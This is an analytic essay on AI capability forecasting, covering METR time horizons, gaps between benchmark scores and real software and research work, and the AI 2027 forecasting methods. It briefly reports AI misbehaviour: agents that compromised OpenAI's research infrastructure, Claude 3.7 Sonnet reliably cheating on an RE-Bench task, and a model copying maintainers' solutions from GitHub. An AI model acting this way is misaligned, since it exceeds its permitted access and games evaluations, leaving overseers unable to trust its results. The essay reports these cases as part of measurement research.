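All three figures predate the March 2026 correction, which probably changed them little. If it had cut the horizons at the end of a two-year trend by 20% and left those at the start unchanged, a doubling time of 89 days would have become 92. Malo and colleagues also calculated a doubling time close to METR's 131 days, using later data. Theirs was about 129 days since 2023.

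The longest period has the advantage of averaging over several changes in how companies train AI. In its January note, METR still described the long-run rate of one doubling every six to seven months as one of the most important numbers in its original paper, along with the forecast that AIs would reach month-long tasks around 2030. But the models of early 2026 were already well above that trend. The 196-day figure also combines two sets of tasks, because METR did not retest its oldest models on the new suite.

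The shortest period reflects current training methods, but few models fall within it, and its rate may not last. METR had only six data points when it first raised the possibility of faster growth since 2024, according to the *METR Time Horizons* post. A forecaster who accepts that post's argument for a slowdown should use the fast rate for the next year or so and a slower one afterwards, which would give a date between those in the first and last rows of the table.

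### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version of the chart on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, the new version includes tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

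Both figures are second-hand, and "about a working week" is vaguer than a measured horizon. If it means 40 hours, a 2,000-hour horizon is 5.6 doublings away, or 20 months at the new rate. A 4x discount would add 7 months, and a return to the 196-day doubling time would add 16 months. So even with a better suite, the date still depends more on the growth rate than on how much the forecaster discounts the latest score.

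The 3.6-month doubling time, about 110 days, falls between METR's January figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. It gives no sign that the slowdown predicted for 2026 or 2027 had begun by November. But the tasks changed again, so some of the difference from the January figures could come from the change in suite, as it did when METR moved from 1.0 to 1.1.

Longer tasks should reduce the kind of uncertainty that affected Sol's horizon, because a few disputed runs have less influence on where the curve crosses 50% when a suite contains many tasks that the best models fail. However, the human times could become a bigger problem. Few people will spend weeks on a test task, so METR will probably have to estimate the times for many of the new ones, and its estimates have been less accurate than its timings. Kinniment and colleagues write in the update's title that AI capabilities "are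 getting harder to measure", and they cover robustness checks and diagnostics of the time horizon in separate sections.

The results on judgement are relevant to a different problem, which is that AI companies train their models on the kind of task METR uses. This isn't contamination if it makes the model better at new tasks of that type, and a reviewer who reads the runs will find nothing wrong. But it can make horizons grow faster than the abilities a forecaster cares about. MIT Technology Review reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

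Models in the November update designed no useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that the models did worse on open-ended tasks. This could be because training favoured checkable tasks or because judgement is harder to acquire, and the results don't show which.

The weak results on judgement are mainly a reason to raise a forecast's threshold. They don't show that a model with a 40-hour horizon failed the 40-hour tasks, so they don't justify lowering the forecast's starting value.

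## How far test results overstate real software work

A computer can usually check coding tasks, unlike the judgement tasks in METR's November update, by running a project's tests and comparing the program's output with the correct output. But code can pass every test and still be unfit to use, so a time horizon based on automatic scoring may overstate how well models do real software work even when no model cheats.

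### Code that passes its tests

METR first measured this gap in its *Research Update* (August 2025), in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each task, and 1.3 hours on average. In 38% of its attempts, the model passed the hidden tests that came with the maintainers' own solutions. METR's staff then read 15 attempts and found none that a maintainer could merge into the project without substantial extra work, even among the four that had passed the tests.

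All four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation, but only one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each one, about a third of the time the original tasks took. On the forum LessWrong, METR cautioned that the sample was small and that readers shouldn't take the absolute numbers too seriously. The two projects also have stricter standards than most software.

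The gap appeared only when people judged the code. By the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well on real projects as its horizon implied. METR's curve for the model gives a success rate of about 43% on a 1.3-hour task, close to the 38% that METR observed, so the tasks weren't unusually hard for it. Shortcuts don't explain the gap either, because METR threw out the several runs in which the model found the maintainers' solution on GitHub.

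METR (2026) repeated the comparison in March with more tasks and better judges. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for 95 tasks, without knowing which changes came from an AI. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 68%. An AI with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore score 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

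METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons. The last column divides one rounded horizon by the other.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2x |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5x |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9x |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20x |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6x |

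METR puts the figure for Sonnet 4.5 at roughly 7x, and the geometric mean of the five ratios is about 6x. This is the most direct evidence for a discount on real software work, but there are good reasons to treat 7x as a high estimate. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified span a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extend its curves beyond the data to find the 50% points. It also appears to have fitted the maintainers' curve to their raw decisions, without adjusting for strict reviewers. If so, an AI had to reach about 74% of the human acceptance rate to hit the 50% point, because the maintainers accepted only 68% of good human work.

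The AI models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises a change after a maintainer objects. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the AIs.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write them to confirm one specific change, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. In a small and not quite random sample, METR found that the tests had rejected acceptable work on 1 of 27 tasks. On that evidence, correcting for this error would raise the models' scores only slightly.

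Repair time gives a much smaller discount than merge decisions do. If a change needs 26 minutes of repair on a task that takes 78 minutes from scratch, it still saves two-thirds of the work, so counting it as a full success overstates the labour it replaces by 1.5x. The true overstatement is larger, because this figure leaves out failed attempts and the time spent finding faults. At a 4-month doubling time, the difference between 1.5x and the 7x from merge decisions shifts a forecast by about nine months. Which discount applies depends on whether the forecast milestone allows a person, or another AI, to finish the job.

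The March data are weak evidence about the growth rate. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only models that had led the field at release. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores. METR's interval for the difference in doubling times spans more than 13 years, so a forecaster can't use the study to justify projecting a slower trend.

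Epoch AI describes SWE-bench Verified as mainly a test of simple bug fixes. The human solutions in METR's sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with over 500 in the August study. Longer tasks leave more room for the faults that maintainers object to, but they may also give a model more chances to find and correct its own mistakes.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

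AI companies can observe how their models do on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) examined the tasks that the company's research staff gave to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would have taken, and an AI judged whether each had succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks in the 4 to 8 hour group had needed at least one human intervention.

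The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of 4 to 8 hours. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code to serve models to users.

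Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, uses these data against the benchmark forecasts. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he explained why he doubts that AI will soon improve itself explosively. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November, he estimated that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks was 16 minutes, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. He estimated that the equivalent horizon at Google was about nine minutes, based on a single-period chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini Argon.

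Naam compares OpenAI's and Google's figures with the 80% horizons he would expect from the models' ECI scores, using the rule that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The expected horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He finds that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimates real task lengths by more than 100x. He argues the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or an extension of METR's chart would predict.

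OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. If METR's curve applies and the tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their time ranges, then the two success rates determine both the slope and the horizon.

| OpenAI research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

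Naam's conclusion holds in this check, but the size of the effect depends on the reliability level. At METR's reported doubling time of 3.6 months, the benchmark trend would have doubled 1.9 times over those seven months. The in-house 50% horizon doubled 1.4 times, so its gap to the benchmark trend widened by a factor of about 1.5. For the 80% horizon, the gap widened by a factor of about 3.

The 80% row is extremely sensitive to small changes in the success rates, because it extends the curve down to tasks ten times shorter than those in either group. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and its doubling time under 8 months. The 50% horizon would have barely changed. Naam had success rates for more task lengths, so his 16 minutes is more reliable than this reconstruction, and the match between the two is partly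 luck.

The effect on a forecast is large even at 50%. A horizon that starts at about 40 hours (one reading of the reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish a week's work) and doubles every 3.6 months would reach 2,000 hours in 20 months, around June 2028. A horizon that starts at 2.2 hours and doubles every 5.0 months would take 49 months, until late 2030. The lower start accounts for 15 of the extra 29 months and the slower growth for the other 14.

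### How much of the gap is the models' fault

Naam compares 80% horizons with 80% horizons, which avoids the common mistake of counting a difference in reliability as inflation. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, so comparing OpenAI's 16 minutes with METR's headline 50% horizon would make that mistake. But the benchmark horizon he uses is estimated from ECI scores, and METR's 80% horizon is less trustworthy than its 50% horizon. METR explains that it gets both from one two-parameter curve, so better results on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

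The task lengths may also be based on people who work at different speeds. Naam reports estimates that a specialist could be as much as 10x faster than the people METR timed. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how long its own researchers would take, the unit of measurement could account for up to 10x of the 33x gap, leaving as little as about 3x for the models. This would not fix a forecast whose threshold is in hours of expert work, but it would mean that AIs are not failing at anywhere near 33 times the rate the chart implies.

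Staff choose which tasks to give the agents, and their choices change. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement since March may come from researchers delegating different work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). If half the tasks were monitoring and half were model-serving code, the success rates above would average 52%. With a quarter monitoring and three-quarters code, the average would fall to 39% with no change in the model. OpenAI's September report describes shifts in both directions: more monitoring and technical help, but also longer and higher-level tasks. The in-house growth rate could therefore be too high or too low.

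The summer of 2026 was also an unusual time to measure progress at OpenAI. In July the company temporarily shut down the service that runs its training containers because agents had compromised its research infrastructure. From 7 August it restricted Astra, its strongest model, to more secure environments. These steps may have kept the best agents away from some ordinary work, which would flatten the June to October trend. They can't explain why agents still failed more than half of the 2 to 4 hour tasks in October.

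An 80% bar also assumes that a competent person would reach it. The maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of changes that their own projects had accepted, so by that standard even good human work would have had no 80% horizon. OpenAI's judge was an AI with different criteria, and it left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could raise or lower the agents' scores. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

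Some of the forecasters Naam criticises had allowed for a gap. Lifland's 20x increase in AI 2027's threshold covers much of the more than 100x gap that Naam finds, leaving a factor of over 5. METR had also warned in January that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate tasks up to that length. Its horizons already varied between fields, and were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software. A 33x gap between a benchmark and one company's internal work is large, but differences of that size are normal for this measure.

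80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forecast dates depend most on whether the gap is a fixed delay or keeps growing, and seven months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which.

### METR's trials with developers

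METR measured usefulness more directly in early 2025 by letting experienced open-source developers use AI on some of their tasks, chosen at random, and comparing the times. The developers were slower with AI. The 18 tasks in METR's August study came from this trial. Many of the trial's tasks were about as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, so judging by the horizon alone, AI should have helped. METR thinks it didn't partly because code can pass tests without being mergeable.

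Unlike the earlier study, METR's follow-up *Progress Report* (2026) suggests that more recent models speed developers up materially. But METR no longer trusts the method to show by how much, because some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks. They expected AI to make that work faster and did not want to do it without AI.

Trials understate AI's speed-up when developers keep out tasks that AI makes faster. Suppose AI halves the time needed for five of ten one-hour tasks and doesn't change the other five. It saves 2.5 hours, or 25%. If the developer keeps three of the five faster tasks out of the trial, the trial covers seven tasks and finds a saving of one hour, or 14%. The bias grows as AI improves, because developers have more tasks they don't want to do by hand. Many also now run several agents at once, so the time from start to finish of a task no longer measures the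 work it took.

The trials show that a discount taken from early 2025 may be out of date, since AI went from slowing developers down to speeding them up within about a year, but they can't be used to calculate a new one. METR notes that converting a horizon into a speed-up requires data on how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. A model can fail most long tasks and still be very useful to someone who knows which short tasks to give it. In an OpenAI survey reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. These researchers were judging their own company's product, but the 46% success rate also came from their tasks.

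### What a discount should correct

The comparisons above imply discounts from 1.5x to 41x. The table shows how long each would delay a forecast with a constant 4-month doubling time. The rows overlap, so a forecaster should not add the delays together.

| Comparison | Discount | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write a change against time saved by one that passes its tests | 1.5x | 2.3 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon by tests against its horizon by maintainers | 7x | 11.2 months |
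| Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon against its 80% horizon, both on METR's tasks | 10x | 13.5 months |
| A 40-hour benchmark horizon against OpenAI's in-house 50% horizon | 18x | 16.7 months |
| Expected 80% horizon against Naam's figure for OpenAI | 33x | 20.2 months |
| Expected 80% horizon against Naam's figure for Google | 41x | 21.4 months |

Little of this overstatement comes from false scores, such as those the model would have earned by copying the maintainers' solution from GitHub. Code that passes the tests without solving the problem is close to a false score, and METR found one such case among the four passing changes it read in August 2025. A false score is a reason to lower a forecast's starting value, but the evidence from real work adds little to the discount for cheating and contamination, because most of the rejected code worked.

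Test results overstate real software work mostly because the tasks differ from the job, even when the scores are accurate. METR's tasks are self-contained, well defined and need little background knowledge, whereas most months-long projects involve other people. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an extreme case. Researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within a day and answered criticism by adding caveats. There were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Still, nothing suggests that the agents' high scores on checkable tasks were false.

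The natural correction for this kind of gap is a higher threshold. If progress doubles in speed once the horizon reaches 20 hours, as in the earlier example, a 7x higher threshold adds only 5.6 months to the forecast, while a 7x lower starting horizon adds 11.2. OpenAI's data complicate the choice because the tasks are AI research, the work that is supposed to produce the speed-up. If the 20 hours must be hours of real research work, a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours is 3.2 doublings short, or about 13 months. A forecaster who believes the in-house figures should therefore delay the speed-up as well as raise the threshold.

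The success rate a forecast requires is a separate choice. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, calls 50% a low bar and objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's graph doesn't address reliable performance at all. He acknowledges that the 80% version has the same general shape at a much lower level. If the shapes match, switching to 80% delays the date by a fixed amount, about 13 months in the table. METR agrees that some work needs success rates of 98% or more before automating it is worthwhile, but it would need around 300 highly varied tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon. No benchmark can therefore be used to set the discount for that kind of work.

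## AI 2027's first method: extending the time-horizon trend

Lifland and Jurkovic required 80% reliability of AI 2027's superhuman coder, partly because METR publishes 80% horizons. Their first method, from April 2025, extends the trend in those horizons until it reaches the length a superhuman coder would need. The AI Futures Project has since replaced this method, but it is still a good test case because Lifland and Jurkovic published every parameter, so a reader can trace how discounting an input changes the forecast date.

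### The inputs

The table gives each forecaster's median values, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon required for a superhuman coder | 10 work-years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 to 4,000 hours) |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance of constant, shortening and lengthening doublings | 45%, 45%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
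| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Lead of unreleased models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |
| Speed of algorithmic progress once the superhuman coder exists | 8.5x (2.5 to 40) | 5.5x (2 to 20) |
| Resulting date | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) |

The forecasters started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon, which they entered with no uncertainty. For the doubling time, they weighed three trends: 7 months on METR's tasks since 2019, 3.5 months on the same tasks since 2024, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified since late 2023. The fastest trend comes from SWE-bench Verified, whose answers are public. The geometric mean of the other two doubling times is 4.9 months.

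The forecasters disagree most about the required horizon. Lifland's ten years includes the 20x allowance described earlier, partly because the people METR timed were new to the code and took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in METR's own software. Jurkovic replies that those people themselves have a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI could outdo humans at many coding tasks long before its horizon reaches ten years. He expects an AI with a one-month horizon to automate large parts of AI research with a little help from colleagues.

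A superhuman coder must also work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and the company must be able to run 30 copies for each engineer on 5% of its computing power. AIs were already cheaper and faster than people on METR's tasks, so the forecasters allowed only four months to meet these requirements. They then subtracted 1.2 months because a company has its best model before the public does.

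The last input is the speed-up from AI itself. Lifland and Jurkovic counted better algorithms as half of AI progress and more computing power as the other half. AI speeds up only the algorithms. If m is the factor by which it does so, overall progress runs at

speed = (1 + m) ÷ 2

The forecast sets m at about 1.1 in early 2025 and has it climb to 8.5 (Lifland) or 5.5 (Jurkovic) by the time the superhuman coder arrives. The code raised m by a constant percentage for each unit of progress. Adding up the time spent at each speed gives a wait that is 52% of its original length with Lifland's values and 60% with Jurkovic's.

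### The 2x and 4x discounts by hand

Lifland's ten work-years are 20,000 hours, which is 80,000 times the starting horizon, or 16.3 doublings. With a constant doubling time, the sum is

16.3 × 4.5 = 73.3 months of progress at the 2024 pace
(73.3 + 4) × 0.52 − 1.2 = 39.3 months

Counting from April 2025 puts the superhuman coder's arrival in July 2028. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the 73.3 months shrink to 36.9 and the date becomes December 2026. Lifland's published median of August 2027 falls between the two dates, which suggests that the hand calculation reproduces most of what the simulation does.

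A 2x discount on the starting horizon adds one doubling, and a 4x discount adds two.

| Forecaster and growth | Date with no discount | 2x discount | 4x discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, constant doubling time | July 2028 | +2.4 months | +4.7 months |
| Lifland, each doubling 10% shorter | December 2026 | +0.4 months | +0.8 months |
| Jurkovic, constant doubling time | July 2027 | +2.7 months | +5.4 months |
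| Jurkovic, each doubling 10% shorter | October 2026 | +0.9 months | +1.8 months |

If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true time horizon had been under four minutes instead of 15, Lifland's superexponential date would have moved by about three and a half weeks.

The delays are small even with a constant doubling time, where two extra doublings ought to add 9 months. This is because the method sets the speed-up, m, by the fraction of the required progress completed, starting at 1.1 however weak the AI is. The extra doublings therefore get the same average speed-up as all the others. If AI's help depended on its true horizon, as in the earlier examples of feedback, the 4x discount would delay the forecast by nearly the full 9 months.

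### What the hand calculation leaves out

The real method is a simulation that runs thousands of times, drawing each input except the starting horizon from its distribution. The AI Futures Project later compared the median run with a run that used only median inputs and found little difference. But a single calculation can't reproduce a 2025 to 2039 interval. It also can't show exactly how far a discount moves the overall median, which depends on a mixture of constant and superexponential runs. With Lifland's values, a 4x discount should move the median by 0.8 to 4.7 months.

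The table omits the 10% of runs in which doublings get longer. In those runs, Lifland's date is in 2032 before any discount, and a 4x discount adds almost two years. These runs are too few and too late to affect the median much, but they lengthen the tail.

Lifland also expects progress to slow from about 2029, when companies can no longer raise investment or hire researchers at the same rate. A discount that pushes a run past that point delays the forecast by more than the table shows. With a 4x discount, the constant-growth date is December 2028, just before the expected slowdown.

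The biggest simplification in these calculations is that they treat inflation as a constant factor, which doesn't change the doubling time. If a 4x inflation had instead built up entirely over the 24 months before the forecast, the doubling time would be 7.2 months rather than 4.5, by the formula given earlier. Lifland's constant-growth date would then be 30.6 months later, and his superexponential date 12.9 months later.

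### The dispute over the starting horizon

Peter Johnson, whose suggestions led Lifland to revise the method in May 2025, ran the code with a range of starting time horizons, some as short as 15 nanoseconds, and reported that its output hardly depended on the length of task that AI could currently do. He attributed this to the superexponential runs, which must finish within ten times the first doubling time, and to the speed-up from AI, which shortens every run further.

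Lifland disagreed at first. He thought the medians in Johnson's own graph, which ranged from 2027 to 2035, were very different results. He found it reasonable that the most likely year stayed around 2027 or 2028, because he expected progress to slow after that.

The hand calculation suggests that each of them was describing a different half of the simulation. An AI that starts at 15 nanoseconds is 35.8 doublings behind one that starts at 15 minutes. With a constant doubling time, this moves Lifland's date from July 2028 to July 2035. With superexponential growth, the date moves from December 2026 to April 2027, so an AI that can do almost nothing would still become a superhuman coder two years after the forecast was made.

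Another commenter asked whether it made sense to give such an AI a 10% chance of becoming a superhuman coder within a year. Lifland then agreed that the method gave unreasonable results when the starting horizon was very low, because it kept the chance of superexponential growth the same.

The nanosecond test is extreme, but this method also responds too little to a 2x or 4x discount. Both failures occur because it ties the doubling time to the calendar. The AI Futures Project later proposed tying the doubling time to the AI's horizon instead. For an AI whose true horizon is 3.75 minutes, the two doublings before the 15-minute mark would then take 5.6 and 5 months. The 4x discount would delay Lifland's superexponential date by 5.5 months instead of 0.8, or by about 10 months if AI's help also depended on the true horizon.

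### What the date rests on

The next table shows how many months the date moves when only one of Lifland's inputs changes. Every row keeps the published speed-up.

| Change | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 4x discount on the starting horizon | +4.7 | +0.8 |
| Doubling time of 5 months instead of 4.5 | +4.3 | +2.1 |
| Doubling time of 7 months instead of 4.5 | +21.3 | +10.7 |
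| Required horizon of 1,200 years instead of 10 | +16.3 | +2.2 |
| Required horizon of 6 months instead of 10 years | −10.2 | −2.4 |
| Each doubling 5% shorter instead of 10% | does not apply | +7.4 |

Choosing one column over the other moves the forecast date by 19 months, four times as much as a 4x discount does under constant growth. In the first column, the date depends on the doubling time and the required horizon, which Lifland could only place between a month and 1,200 years. In the second, the required horizon matters much less, and the date depends mainly on the first doubling time and the 10% by which each later doubling time shrinks.

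An error in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score has little effect on the forecast date only because the date depends mostly on judgements about how growth behaves at horizons no AI has reached and how long a task a superhuman coder must manage. Benchmark inflation can still affect the date through the doubling time. A half-month error in the doubling time, roughly what dropping the SWE-bench Verified trend might cause, moves the superexponential date more than twice as far as a 4x discount on the starting horizon.

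### titotal's case against the curve

In June 2025, a computational physicist writing as titotal published the most detailed criticism of the superexponential curve. With Lifland and Jurkovic's numbers, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months of progress at the 2024 pace. titotal argued that such an odd curve needed strong support, though this didn't automatically rule it out, since a formula can be a fair approximation over a short period. In the original version, the 10% by which each doubling time shrinks was fixed, with no uncertainty or explanation.

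titotal found the supporting arguments weak. One was that the delay between finishing a model and releasing it had shrunk, which supposedly hid some of the acceleration. titotal showed that a shrinking delay would make progress look faster than it was, and the authors withdrew the argument. Another was the comparison with people's one-month and two-month tasks. titotal doubted that it holds for language models, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones. The last was the faster growth since 2024, which rested on few models and could equally be a one-off gain or a new constant rate.

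titotal also ran the method backwards to see whether it reproduced the past. The superexponential curve matched the old horizons badly, and the implied factor for AI's help in 2022 was about 0.6, as though AI tools had been slowing research down. Finally, titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's data. They matched the existing points about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other only a few months.

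The AI Futures Project replied later in the year and traced the bad fit largely to a mistake in the code. The forecasters had meant AI's contribution (m − 1) to grow by a constant percentage, but the code applied the percentage to m. Halfway to the superhuman coder, m should have been 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. With the mistake fixed, the superexponential curve fitted the past much better, though the forecasters admitted that this was partly luck because they had never checked the fit. In the hand calculation, AI's contribution now shortens the wait to 65% of its original length instead of 52%. That puts Lifland's two dates at May 2027 and May 2029, and a 4x discount delays them by 1.0 and 5.9 months respectively. In the full simulation, the correction delayed his median by about 9 months.

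They kept the superexponential curve. They agreed that their original reasoning was underdeveloped and that the recent acceleration was poor evidence, but said they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. Their main argument is that a sufficiently advanced AI would beat people at coding tasks of every length. Its horizon, measured in human time, would then be infinite, which growth with a constant doubling time never reaches. In the original document, Lifland and Jurkovic had been less sure, noting that an AI's success rate might keep falling as tasks get longer, as people's does. The AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026) has a segment on this question.

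The infinite-horizon argument is reasonable, but it concerns only the end of the curve. It would still hold if growth stayed exponential until horizons reached a year and accelerated only after that. Lifland's intuition is that the acceleration becomes substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. When he compared his estimates with the formula, he concluded that the formula was too aggressive at short horizons, and a 15-minute starting point is very short.

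Some of the changes came before the exchange with titotal. In the May 2025 revision, Lifland made superexponential growth more likely as the horizon rises. Only a quarter of runs began with superexponential growth, and the median moved 5 months later. A better treatment of diminishing returns to research added 13 months, more than any other change. Together, the changes moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029, and fixing the coding mistake moved it further, to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

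A new model followed in December 2025, and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) estimates that the forecast has shifted by roughly three to five years in total since April. No plausible reduction in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon could have moved the old forecast that far.

### Inflation and the odds of superexponential growth

A forecaster who thinks the scores were inflated still has to decide whether to revise the 45%. Inflated scores affect the two kinds of support for it differently.

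The empirical support is the faster growth since 2024, which inflated scores could explain in part or in full. In one year, the recent 3.5-month doubling time produces 3.4 doublings and the long-run 7-month one produces 1.7. That is a 3.3x difference in growth, so if inflation had grown by that much during the year, it would account for the entire acceleration. If inflation had grown by 2x, the corrected doubling time would be 4.9 months, still faster than the long-run trend but much less striking.

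The argument about infinite horizons doesn't depend on benchmark scores, so inflated scores don't weaken it. But if the true horizon is lower than the measured one, the point where the argument starts to apply is further off.

Evidence of inflation should therefore lower the probability that growth is already superexponential, but leave the probability that it eventually becomes superexponential roughly unchanged. The size of the reduction depends on whether the inflation is recent. Under Lifland's original values, the superexponential and constant-growth dates are 19 months apart, so moving 20 percentage points of probability from superexponential to constant growth delays the average date by about 3.8 months. The May revision also cut the superexponential probability by 20 points, from 45% to 25%, which delayed the median by a similar amount, 5 months.

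## AI 2027's second method: RE-Bench and the gaps after it

AI 2027's second method, called benchmarks and gaps, first forecasts when an AI will saturate RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research engineering tasks. It then estimates how long it will take to get from that AI to a superhuman coder, one missing skill at a time. Lifland trusted this method more than the time-horizon extension, and preferred estimating the missing skills separately to allowing for them by requiring a longer horizon.

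### What RE-Bench measures

RE-Bench has seven tasks modelled on the work of engineers at AI companies. In one of them, Optimize LLM Foundry, the AI has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing the resulting model by more than a small tolerance. Each task is scored rather than marked pass or fail, with 0 meaning no improvement on the starting code and 1 meaning matching a solution written by a person.

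Human experts attempted the same tasks. Their median score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and about a tenth of their attempts scored above 1.22, according to Lifland and Jurkovic. The best AI in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6. It could try a task many times and keep its best result, a practice called best-of-K. The forecasters allowed this because the human experts could also check their scores while they worked.

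Lifland and Jurkovic treated RE-Bench as saturated at a score of 1.5. The benchmark's designers had estimated a range for the highest achievable score on each task, and the midpoints of those ranges averaged 1.67. The forecasters chose a slightly lower figure to be sure an AI could reach it. A score of 1.5 beats about 95% of human attempts, and they judged that the best human would average about 1.5 across the tasks. To count as saturating the benchmark, the AI also had to cost no more than a person doing the same work.

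They used only five of the seven tasks. They dropped one because a model could do well on it by luck, and best-of-K would exaggerate that luck. They dropped another, Restricted MLM Architecture, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it and METR had not found a prompt that stopped this.

### The date of saturation

Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped logistic curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a ceiling. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted such a curve to the record scores on RE-Bench:

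score = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−r × (t − t₀)))

Here r sets how steep the curve is, t is the date, and t₀ is the date when the score reaches half its ceiling. Nobody knew the ceiling, so the forecasters assumed a value of about 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The fit put saturation in 2026, and changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved the saturation date by about half a year.

The simulation used saturation dates the forecasters chose themselves. Lifland's 80% interval was September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's was August 2025 to November 2026. They expected the fitted curve to be slightly too fast because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025. If the lognormal distributions start in April 2025, the medians are about October 2026 for Lifland and December 2025 for Jurkovic.

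### Seven gaps

An AI that saturates RE-Bench can still fall well short of a superhuman coder, because the tasks are short, need little background knowledge and come with feedback on the AI's performance. Lifland and Jurkovic listed seven gaps and defined a milestone for crossing each one, each harder than the last. They and professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch separately estimated the size of each gap in months of AI progress at the 2024 pace. The table gives the medians.

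| Gap | What the AI must now be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | Projects that take people about a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger code bases | The same, in files totalling over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Weaker feedback | The same, from a vague description and without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | The same, across several code bases that work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
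| Specialisation | The exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
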